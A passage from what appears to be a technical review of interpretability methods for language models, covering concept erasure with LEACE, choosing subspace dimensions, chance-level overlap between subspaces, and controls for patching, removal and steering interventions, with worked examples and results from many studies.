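In the example, combining the remainder for "go" with concept parts from many contexts gives "goes" 70% of the time and "go" 30% of the time. The remainder for "walk" gives "walks" and "walk" in the same proportions. The remainder therefore has no information about number, and the measure correctly shows that the erasure worked.

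However, many of these combinations would never occur in the real model, and its predictions for them may not be meaningful. Guerner and colleagues accept that the two parts are probably never independent in practice, but they assume independence so that the correct subspace gets the best score.

They tested directions found by LEACE in versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2. The concepts were number in English verbs, gender in French adjectives, and opinions about four aspects of a restaurant. For verb number in GPT-2, the scores were 0.78 for erasure, 0.52 for encapsulation, 0.87 for containment and 1.00 for stability. Removing the direction did not harm other predictions, but the direction alone held only about half of the information about number.

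For one of the restaurant concepts, erasure was 0.74 by the counterfactual measure and 0.27 by the ordinary one, so much of the apparent failure to erase the concept came from correlated features. But for opinions about ambiance in GPT-2, the concept subspace held 9% of the original information and the rest of the representation held 16%, which leaves 75% unaccounted for. The missing information may depend on how the two parts combine, or combining them artificially may have disrupted the model's predictions.

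### Capturing the concept or excluding its correlates

If a concept and another feature are correlated, a subspace that captures everything predictive of the concept will also capture part of the other feature. Suppose a network stores length s and politeness p separately, as h₁ = s + noise and h₂ = p + noise, and the correlation between s and p is 0.8. The difference between the average activations for polite and rude sentences lies along (0.8, 1), which mixes length and politeness.

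LEACE removes this direction and leaves h₁ − 0.8h₂. A logistic regression can no longer learn politeness from this number, but accuracy on length also falls from about 98% to 66%. The number still contains information about politeness, since among long sentences it is higher for a rude sentence than for a polite one 96% of the time.

The researcher could instead require a politeness measure that is uncorrelated with length. That measure would be h₂ − 0.8h₁, which predicts politeness with only 66% accuracy, while h₂ alone would give 98%.

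A third option is to estimate the politeness direction separately for long and short sentences. Both estimates point along h₂, where this network stores politeness. Removing h₂ leaves length intact, but a probe can still predict politeness from length with 88% accuracy, so the subspace fails the zero-leakage test.

He, Li and colleagues proved that no linear method can avoid this conflict, and illustrated it with the task of detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score averages g₁ for images with a collapsed lung and g₀ for the others, whether or not there is a tube. Images with a tube then score higher on average by (0.88 − 0.11)(g₁ − g₀). Erasing the tube information requires this difference to be zero, so g₁ must equal g₀ and the score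 cannot detect a collapsed lung. If a linear score does detect one after the tube information is erased, it must therefore reveal something about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

He, Li and colleagues also developed a version of LEACE that removes the differences between images with and without a tube separately within each diagnosis. These are the AUROCs on new images for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

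| What the probe predicts | No erasure | LEACE | LEACE within diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| The same, better of linear probe and small neural network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The new version preserves much more information about the diagnosis than LEACE does and hides the tube about as well. Some information about the tube still leaks, partly because only about 100 fitting images showed a tube without a collapsed lung. When the researchers fitted both methods on the same images they tested, the linear AUROCs for detecting the tube within the two diagnoses were 0.564 and 0.530 for LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 for the new version. Part of LEACE's leakage within diagnoses therefore comes from the conflict and would remain even with unlimited data.

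The advantage depends on a strong correlation. Most of the 85 pairs of face attributes were only weakly correlated, and across all 85 the improvement in the part of the task loss that the theory addresses was not significant after Holm correction.

The same conflict probably explains some of LEACE's interference in BERT. Some professions have a much larger share of women than others, so their average activations also differ in gender. A subspace that contains all the differences between these averages will include some of gender, and removing it will make gender harder to predict. Estimating the profession subspace separately for men and women would avoid this, but a probe could then still use gender to guess the profession.

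## How many dimensions should a concept subspace have?

The comparisons in BERT and HuBERT fixed the size of each subspace in advance, usually by the number of classes. Adding dimensions to a subspace can only add information about the concept, and a subspace that fills the whole activation space contains everything a probe could use. But it also contains all the information about other concepts, so a researcher who enlarges a subspace to capture more of one concept has to capture more of the others too.

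### Speakers in 40 to 768 dimensions

Naowarat and colleagues measured this trade-off for speaker identity in HuBERT, where every method had left much of the speaker information outside a 40-dimensional subspace. They used LEACE to estimate increasingly large subspaces from recordings of 1,172 speakers instead of 40, and again tested them on 40 new speakers. All values are percentages, and the last two columns are error rates on phones.

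| Speakers used for estimation | Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| 1,172 | 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 1,172 | 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 1,172 | 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 1,172 | 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 1,172 | 400 | 76.7 | 8.7 | 44.9 | 15.2 |
| 1,172 | 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
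| 1,172 | 600 | 78.3 | 5.3 | 19.0 | 21.3 |
| 1,172 | 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |
| 1,172 | 768 (all) | 80.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 | 92.1 |
| *Ideal* | | 80.0 | 2.7 | 92.1 | 12.2 |

With 40 dimensions, the extra speakers raised retention by 12 points and cut leakage by about 15, without reducing purity. Adding dimensions reduced leakage further, but purity fell more for each point of leakage removed. Going from 40 to 100 dimensions lowered leakage by 15.9 points and purity by 5.1, while going from 300 to 400 lowered leakage by only 2.6 points and purity by 15.6.

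The best size therefore depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to hide speakers' identities but keep the words recognisable could remove 500 dimensions, which lowers speaker accuracy to 6.9% and raises phone errors only from 12.2% to 17.1%. But calling those 500 dimensions "the speaker subspace" would be misleading, since a probe can also identify about 70% of phones from them. HuBERT evidently stores phones redundantly, because a probe can read them well both inside and outside those dimensions.

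High retention in a large subspace is also weak evidence that the subspace is special. Suppose two classes are 4 standard deviations apart and the noise is equal in all 768 directions. A linear probe on the whole activation is then 97.7% accurate. A random k-dimensional subspace keeps about √(k/768) of the distance between the classes, so a probe on it is about 68% accurate with 40 dimensions and 97% accurate with 700. Leakage is more informative for large subspaces, because a probe would still be 72% accurate after 700 random dimensions were removed.

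Naowarat and colleagues also tested a BERT model fine-tuned to classify professions. A random 28-dimensional subspace predicted profession with 84.1% accuracy, the same as the whole activation, so any claim that a concept fits into a few dimensions needs a comparison with random subspaces of the same size.

### Rules for choosing the size

| Rule | What the researcher keeps | What changes the number |
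|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | One direction fewer than there are classes | How finely the labels divide the concept |
| Explained variance | The leading directions, until they account for a set share of the variance | The share, and which variance |
| Held-out accuracy | The fewest directions that predict the concept about as well as the whole activation | The probe, the test data and the tolerance |
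| Permutation threshold | Directions stronger than those in shuffled data | The number of examples, and what the shuffle breaks |
| Split-half stability | The most directions on which two halves of the data agree | The number of examples and the tolerance |

The averages of K classes differ along at most K − 1 directions. For HuBERT's 39 phones, the limit is 38 dimensions. For 1,172 speakers, the limit is 1,171, which gives no reduction because only 768 dimensions are available.

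The rule can also give too many dimensions. If a network places the 12 months evenly around a circle, a linear probe with one score per month can tell them apart using only two dimensions, but with limited data the 12 measured averages will span 11, nine of them noise. *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma et al., 2026) proves a related result for languages. The number of dimensions needed to keep L languages distinct, while placing translations of a word close together, grows only with the logarithm of L. About 30 extra dimensions can be enough for 7,000 languages. This shows what is possible, and trained networks may use far more.

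When researchers use explained variance to choose the number of dimensions, the result depends heavily on the threshold. If each direction has 90% of the variance of the one before it, 22 directions account for 90% of the total, 29 for 95%, 38 for 98% and 44 for 99%. The result also depends on which variance they use, because the leading directions of all the activations can miss a concept that is easy to decode but accounts for little of the total variance.

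Held-out accuracy is closer to what most researchers care about, but it often rises slowly as dimensions are added, with no obvious place to stop. In HuBERT, retention is within 5 points of the whole activation at 300 dimensions and within 2 points at 600. Researchers should fix the tolerance in advance and choose the number of dimensions on validation data, as with the choice of a layer.

A common shortcut is to plot a score against the number of dimensions and look for where it levels off. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, did this for 18 reasoning concepts, such as modus ponens, each written in six forms that included English, Python and mathematical notation. They averaged the activations for each concept and took the leading directions of the 18 averages. Their score was the correlation between how similar two texts' activations were and whether the texts shared a concept. In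 Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose from 0.265 with one dimension to 0.354 with five, 0.366 with eight and 0.374 with 17.

They chose 10 dimensions and describe the subspace as genuinely low-dimensional. But 18 averages can't span more than 17 dimensions, so the method would have given a small number for any network. The first 10 directions held 85–87% of the variance between the averages, compared with about 60% for 18 random points with equal variance in every direction. The variance is therefore somewhat concentrated, but much less than "10 out of 4,096" suggests.

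### Principal angles

The stability rule requires a way to compare two subspaces, and principal angles provide one. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on, giving as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. For example, the floor and a wall of a room share the line where they meet, so their first principal angle is 0° and their second is 90°.

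To calculate the angles, we write each subspace as a matrix, A or B, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors. As *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) explains, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles. The sum of the squared cosines equals the sum of the squared entries of AᵀB.

### Three estimates from 2026

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a permutation threshold on Llama-3.1 70B, whose activations have 8,192 dimensions. Given examples of descriptions paired with words, the model had to name the object in a new description, such as "dried grape". The data covered 1,854 objects. Xu and colleagues looked for patterns of differences between these objects that they could recover from the activations of every layer from 38 to 79.

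To build the null distribution, they shuffled the objects 500 times, separately in each layer. They kept each direction whose agreement across layers exceeded the 95th percentile for the direction of the same rank in the shuffled data. This gave 1,180 dimensions, and the count varied only from 1,176 to 1,181 over five runs.

The narrow range shows that the procedure is repeatable but doesn't establish that the concepts need 1,180 dimensions. The shuffle tests whether the layers are unrelated, but each layer of this model adds its output to the previous layer's activation, so a great deal carries over automatically, including any other differences between the descriptions, such as their length.

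Xu and colleagues also tried six other sizes. They found almost perfect agreement between layers at 64 to 1,024 dimensions and much less at 2,048, which they take as support for the threshold. However, 1,854 objects can provide at most 1,854 independent patterns, so some of the 2,048 directions must have been arbitrary.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, 2026) studied a task in which Llama-3-8B infers a relation, such as country to capital, from 12 examples in the prompt. They measured the covariance between the layer-30 activations and a matrix describing the target outputs, and kept the leading directions that accounted for 98% of the covariance's squared size. The main run gave 73 dimensions out of 4,096. The number fell from 69 to 61 as they added data, probably because there was less noise to fit, and stayed between 68 and 74 when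 they varied the number of examples in the prompt. They say there is no single "true" rank and the number depends on the estimator and the threshold.

There were only 34 relations, so their labels can produce at most 34 directions of covariance. In a second task, the model had to infer whether to translate into French or Spanish. One direction is enough to separate two class averages, but the 98% rule selected 92 directions. The target matrices must therefore have contained more than the relation or the language, and the selected dimensions probably include information about individual answers.

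In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how instructions change a model's activations when it judges the same input. They asked models whether a proposed answer was correct, varied the required reply (yes or no, A or B, and so on), and took the differences between the resulting activations. They added differences between affirmative and negated questions from two other tasks. To choose the number of dimensions, they computed a subspace from each half of the data and kept the largest number of leading directions for which every principal angle between the two subspaces was below about 18° (a cosine of at least 0.95). The median number of dimensions for each combination of model and dataset was between 6 and 9.

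The number of dimensions also depends here on which differences are used. The rule gave an average of 6.4 dimensions using only the differences between reply formats, and 2.9 using only the negation pairs. Stable directions are not always useful. A probe trained on "Is the proposed answer correct?" had a median AUROC of 0.694 when the question ended in "incorrect?" instead. Removing three negation directions from the probe raised this to 0.806, and removing the full subspace of about eight dimensions gave 0.805.

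| Study | Dimensions | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 1,180 of 8,192 | Directions in which many layers agree about the differences between inputs more than shuffled layers would |
| Tang and colleagues | 61 to 74 of 4,096 | Directions that account for 98% of the covariance with the target outputs |
| Jang and colleagues | 6 to 9 | Leading directions of change between instructions that recur in both halves of the data |

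These figures depend on the selection rule and the amount of data, so they don't show that concepts take up more space in larger models or that objects are more complex than relations. The permutation threshold admits any detectable direction, however weak, so more data will tend to raise the count. A variance threshold discards weak directions even when they are real. The split-half rule excludes directions that cannot be estimated reliably from the data, and would probably keep more of them with a larger sample.

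### How much overlap is expected by chance?

Researchers also use principal angles to test whether a network stores two concepts in overlapping subspaces. Some overlap is inevitable. In three dimensions, for example, any two planes through the origin share a line, so the sum of the squared cosines of their principal angles is at least 1.

For random subspaces the expected sum is easy to derive. A random b-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains, on average, b/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. Adding this up over a perpendicular directions of length one gives

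expected sum of squared cosines = ab/d

For two random planes in three dimensions, this is 4/3. For two 10-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, it is 100/4,096, or about 0.024.

Many studies divide the sum by the number of dimensions k to get an overlap score between 0 and 1. *Keep It CALM* (2026) notes that the expected score for random subspaces is k/d, which is 0.0024 in this example. Other studies average the unsquared cosines, which gives about 0.04 for the same random subspaces, or report only the smallest angle, about 85°. Each measure needs its own null. *Arithmetic in the Wild* compares average cosines with those of 1,000 random pairs of 16-dimensional subspaces, and *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compares the smallest angle with the 5th percentile from 1,000 random pairs of the same sizes.

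The random-subspace null can be too easy to beat. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for directions that represent what kind of speaker a model has been told it is. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same responses after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. For each of four subject areas, the four leading directions of the differences in activations formed a persona subspace. These subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, 657 times the 4/5,120 expected for random subspaces.

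But subspaces for writing style, which Nadaf built in the same way, overlapped even more across the subject areas, at 0.801. Nadaf replies that style is naturally similar across subjects, and that the better test is whether persona lies inside the style subspace. The overlap between combined eight-dimensional subspaces for persona and style was 0.182, so about 82% of the persona subspace lies outside the style one. This is a fair point, but 0.182 is still about 116 times the random value, so by comparison with random, persona and style would share a subspace too. The random null hardly distinguishes between these cases, and the style control is much more informative than the factor of 657.

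### Activations vary unevenly

The formula ab/d assumes that every direction is equally likely. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and estimated subspaces tend to align with those directions. In Jang and colleagues' models, the leading principal components, typically about eight, contained 98.8% of the squared length of the probe direction (the difference between class averages). Eight random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would contain 0.2% of it on average.

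A made-up example shows how much this matters. Activations have 4,096 dimensions, 10 of which hold half of the variance in equal parts. The other 4,086 share the rest equally. If 10 random vectors are drawn with this pattern of variance, the 10 strong directions account for an average of about 3.8 of the 10 dimensions they span. Two such subspaces overlap mostly among the strong directions, where the same formula gives 3.8 × 3.8/10, or about 1.5. The remaining directions add only 6.2 × 6.2/4,086, or 0.01.

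For unrelated subspaces, the expected sum therefore rises roughly sixtyfold, from 0.024 to about 1.5, and the expected overlap score rises from 0.0024 to about 0.15. An observed score of 0.15 would look like overwhelming evidence of sharing when tested against the even null, although it is the score expected by chance.

The null that allows for this draws its random subspaces from the covariance of the activations.

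1. Estimate the covariance matrix from activations for both concepts together.
2. Draw a random vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance and find the subspace they span. Do the same with b vectors.
3. Calculate the overlap of the two subspaces.
4. Repeat many times and compare the real overlap with the results.

Neuroscientists have used this method to test for unusually low overlap. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* drew 10,000 random subspaces from the covariance of neurons' activity to test whether the subspaces for preparing and making a movement were closer to perpendicular than expected by chance. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze* did the same with 1,000 ten-dimensional subspaces. The choice of null also determines whether such a test can detect low overlap.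 An observed sum of 0.3 could be significantly low if the expected sum is 1.5, but if the expected sum is 0.024, almost any real overlap looks high and it is impossible to show that two subspaces overlap less than chance.

These studies measured overlap with an alignment index, which is the variance that one condition's leading directions capture in the other condition's data, divided by the most that any subspace of that size could capture. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* points out that the index is always 1 when the subspace includes every dimension. The size of the subspace therefore affects the overlap as well as the coverage, so the null has to use subspaces of the same size.

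### Matching the method and the confound

The covariance null still doesn't account for how the researcher found the subspaces. If each concept's subspace consists of the 10 leading directions of its own activations, two unrelated collections of text from the made-up network would both yield the same 10 strong directions, and their overlap score would be close to 1. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) builds its subspaces from leading directions and reports scores of 0.19 to 0.34 between sentiment, political leaning and depression. In 4,096 dimensions, these would be about 80 to 140 times the even null, but the paper can reasonably call them low because this method could easily have produced much higher ones.

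Shuffling one concept's labels and refitting its subspace gives a null that accounts for the fitting method. For a difference in class averages, this null is close to the covariance null, because the difference between two randomly chosen groups varies in the same directions as the activations do. The weights of linear discriminant analysis divide by the variance, so shuffled labels give directions that favour low variance. In the made-up network, these would overlap about as little as the even null predicts. The right null for the same two concepts can therefore depend on whether the researcher compares differences in averages or classifier weights.

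*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) compares the subspaces for answers in two languages with uniformly random subspaces and with subspaces from independently trained models. The second baseline controls for the method, but probably not for the uneven variance within one model, since another model's high-variance directions will usually be different.

A shared confound can make an overlap look significant under all these nulls. Suppose politeness and formality both correlate with length, and consider the network that stores only length. Both differences in class averages then lie along the length direction u, so the principal angle between the two "concepts" is 0°. Shuffling the politeness labels freely usually gives a lower null overlap, so the observed overlap can look significant. Shuffling them within strata of equal length keeps the refitted direction along u, so the null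 overlap is also close to 1 and the apparent link is no longer significant.

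## Does the model use the direction that was found?

All the measures so far describe what a researcher can decode from the activations, but the network may not use that information. If the weights of later layers map a direction to zero, that direction has no effect on the output, however well a probe can decode it.

### Syntax probes and syntax tests

If language models used the syntax that probes find, models with better probe scores might also do better on tests of syntax. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, using 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their probes predicted which word in a sentence depends on which. They tested syntax with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs where a model succeeds if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

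None of the three kinds of probe significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy (p = 0.117 for the best-known kind). Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words like "herself" with their antecedents showed a significant correlation after Holm correction, and only for two of the probes. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result because a control probe for word similarity, which has little to do with syntax, predicted accuracy on another phenomenon.

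The study rules out a very strong relationship but not a moderate one. The reported fit for the best-known probe corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models the 95% interval is about −0.08 to 0.57. Many of the models belong to the same families, so there are fewer than 32 independent cases.

The researchers also compared the probe's and the model's results on individual sentences. In three of four difficult test sets, for most models, either the probe found the crucial dependency but the model chose the wrong sentence, or the reverse, in 40–60% of cases. Some disagreement is unavoidable when the success rates differ. If a probe finds the dependency in 90% of sentences and the model chooses correctly in 50%, the results must differ in at least 40% of sentences.

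This evidence is correlational. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activation and watch the output.

### Three interventions and their controls

Let v be a direction of length one, h an activation, and h′ the activation for another input.

| Intervention | New activation | Basic control |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | h − (v·h)v | Remove a random subspace of the same dimension |
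| Patching | h + (v·h′ − v·h)v | Patch a random subspace of the same dimension |
| Steering | h + αv | Add a random vector of the same length |

Controls are necessary because almost any large change to an activation can disturb the output. In the steering test on types of reasoning, for instance, five of 20 random directions did at least as well as the real one.

Tang and colleagues patched their subspace for relations such as country to capital from one prompt into another, and 58.8% of the model's answers switched to the new relation, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same dimension, 3.3% for a subspace from an unrelated task and 2.5% with no intervention.

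Random directions can be too weak a control when every direction is equally likely. In the earlier made-up network, 10 of 4,096 dimensions hold half of the variance. Patching 10 random dimensions transfers on average 0.24% of the squared difference between two activations, while patching the 10 strong ones transfers about half of it and is therefore a far larger intervention.

Two steering vectors of equal length can have very different effects even when neither is related to the concept. A random vector has only about 5% of its length in the 10 strong dimensions, while a vector drawn from the covariance of the activations has about 70%. If later layers respond mainly to those dimensions, the second vector will have about 14 times the effect of the first.

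A better control is the difference between the average activations of two randomly chosen groups of inputs, rescaled to the length of the real vector. Another is a direction fitted by the same method for an unrelated concept, as in Tang and colleagues' second control. For removal and patching, the researcher should also compare how much each intervention changes the activation.

### Amnesic probing

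In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) were among the first to combine probing with removal. They used iterative nullspace projection to remove linguistic properties from BERT's final activations, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. These are the results, in percent, when BERT could see the word it had to predict.

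| Property | Directions removed, out of 768 | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

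BERT's word accuracy was about 94% before any removal. A probe could detect the start of a phrase well above the 59.3% from guessing, but removing this information did not lower word accuracy, so the final prediction step does not seem to depend on it. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered word accuracy by 32 points, compared with about four for random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses something in the removed subspace.

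The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. Elazar and colleagues conclude that these relations are important for predicting words, but removing 738 random directions hurt prediction nearly as much as removing the directions found for the relations. When BERT had to predict hidden words, the task it was trained on, accuracy was 4.7% after either removal. LEACE would remove at most 40 directions for these 41 labels, which would allow a fairer test.

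A second control tests whether the removal also erased other information. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that removing the relations also removed much other information. The full recovery for parts of speech is less conclusive because the label is a clue to the word. Adding labels raised accuracy by three to four points even when the activations were intact.

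### Can patching open a dormant pathway?

Removal can destroy too much. Patching can also succeed for the wrong reason, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input x, the hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) are (x, 0, x), and the output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x. The first value varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected but dormant, since it is always zero. Only the third carries x to the output.

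Now patch from the input 5 into the input 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2.

1. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4).
2. The part of this difference along the direction is (2, 2, 0).
3. The patched activation is (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

The patch works perfectly although the direction excludes h₃. The disconnected number supplies the variation and the dormant one turns it into an effect.

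Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave milk to", the model can complete it with "Mary". They looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. They searched in one multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and in the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. In the table, 0% means the patch had no effect on the model's preference for the right name, and 100% means it cancelled that preference on average.

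| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction's effect depends mostly on its disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the layer's weights with random ones and found a direction with a stronger effect. This is the strongest evidence against the model using the MLP direction, because it shows that such a direction can exist regardless of what the layer has learned.

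Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several of the researchers who developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how networks distribute information. They also object that h₃ in the tiny network would fail the test of keeping only the connected part, since the patched output would be 1.8 instead of 5.

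That figure results from leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Rescaling the vector to length one, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5 for both h₃ and the suspicious direction. The two directions have the same connected part because the network has only one output, so the test cannot distinguish them. The test can be informative in an MLP layer, which has many outputs.

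Wu and colleagues' stronger objection to the experiments is that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. When they repeated the search, they got 4% for the MLP layer and 70% for the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because it trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction might only produce one particular answer.

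The two groups largely agree on the measurements but disagree about whether effects that normally cancel out are part of the model's mechanism. Makelov and colleagues seem to have the better argument about how GPT-2 ordinarily chooses the name, because the whole layer contributes almost nothing. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where no signal from earlier layers can bypass the patch.

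### Later tests of patching

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four language models so that they knew when a patch had used one. The pathways were silent on every ordinary test prompt. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of DAS successes came mainly from the planted pathways, for the three kinds of pathway that produce unusual activity in single neurons. Checking whether the patched activation looked unnatural did not help detect these cases, because on this task the patched activations tended to be closer to natural ones when the success came through a planted pathway than when it was genuine.

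Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful patches in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models depended on unusual activity in later neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one test of verb agreement, where they had prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Their detector did not reliably find planted pathways that kept every neuron within its normal range, so the low figures could be underestimates. An optimised search will exploit a dormant pathway if one exists, but it is still uncertain how often ordinary models contain such pathways.

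A learned direction can also have too large an effect. In GPT-2's residual stream, the direction scored 140.7%, while the whole activation, which contains it, scored 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect.

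Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective, since DAS is usually trained to make the effect as large as possible. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction for the sentiment of film reviews moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input. Researchers should therefore report the effect of patching the whole activation alongside that of any learned direction, and should not treat a larger effect from the direction as extra evidence that the model uses it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) avoids this objective by choosing subspaces that share little information instead of those with the largest effect.

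### How a confound survives an intervention

None of these controls separates a concept from its confound. Suppose a network stores message length along u and politeness along v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors and each feature has a value of ±1. In the unbalanced collection, the difference between the polite and rude averages is proportional to 0.8u + v. Suppose also that the model's tendency to thank the user depends only on message length.

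Steering along the mixed direction will make the model thank the user more, and steering along random directions will have a much smaller effect, so a researcher could easily conclude that the model uses politeness. These changes in the tendency to thank also show that choosing message pairs of equal length does not solve the problem for patching.

| What the researcher patches | Messages differ only in politeness | Messages differ only in length |
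|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed direction | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Politeness direction v | 0 | 0 |
| Length direction u | 0 | 2 |

The 0.98 arises in the same way as the effect in Makelov and colleagues' tiny network. The messages differ by 2v, and the patch moves the activation by the part of 2v that lies along the mixed direction, which is 0.98u + 1.22v. The patch therefore changes the length component even though the messages differ only in politeness. Patching the whole activation gives the correct answer of zero because it transfers only differences that exist between the two messages.

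Tang and colleagues' result may be confounded in this way. Patching their 73-dimensional subspace from a prompt with good examples into one with scrambled examples restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while patching all the other dimensions restored none. But both prompts ended in the same question, so the subspace could have carried the answer instead of the relation. Patching it from a question about France's capital into one about Japan's would distinguish the two. The model should answer "Tokyo" if the subspace carries the relation "capital of", and "Paris" if it carries the answer.

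### Measuring both effects

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, measured both the intended effect and the side effects of changing neurons. They shifted selected neurons in multilingual BERT by a multiple of the difference between class averages, for instance from masculine to feminine. They counted how often the output became a different form of the same word, such as "made" instead of "makes", and how often it was wrong in any way. Shifting 50 neurons in layer 2 for Spanish gender made 49% of the predicted words wrong, and 37% were wrong in the intended way. Setting 50 neurons to zero had almost no effect.

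Antverg and Belinkov found that the best neurons for probing were not the best for intervening. One probe-based ranking picked the most informative small sets of neurons but usually had the weakest effect on the output when used to choose neurons for intervention. A simple ranking by the difference between class averages usually had the strongest effect. However, the comparison favours the simple ranking, because the intervention changes each neuron in proportion to that same difference. Antverg and Belinkov matched the number of neurons but not the size of the change, so part of the simple ranking's advantage may come from larger changes.

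In the politeness example, the researcher could estimate a politeness direction from messages of equal length and a length direction from equally polite messages. The researcher would then steer the model by the same amount along each direction and record how often it thanks the user and how it answers a question about the message's length. If the model uses the politeness direction, steering along it should change how often the model thanks the user but not its answers about length. If only the length direction changes how often the model thanks the user, the original effect came from message length, the confound.
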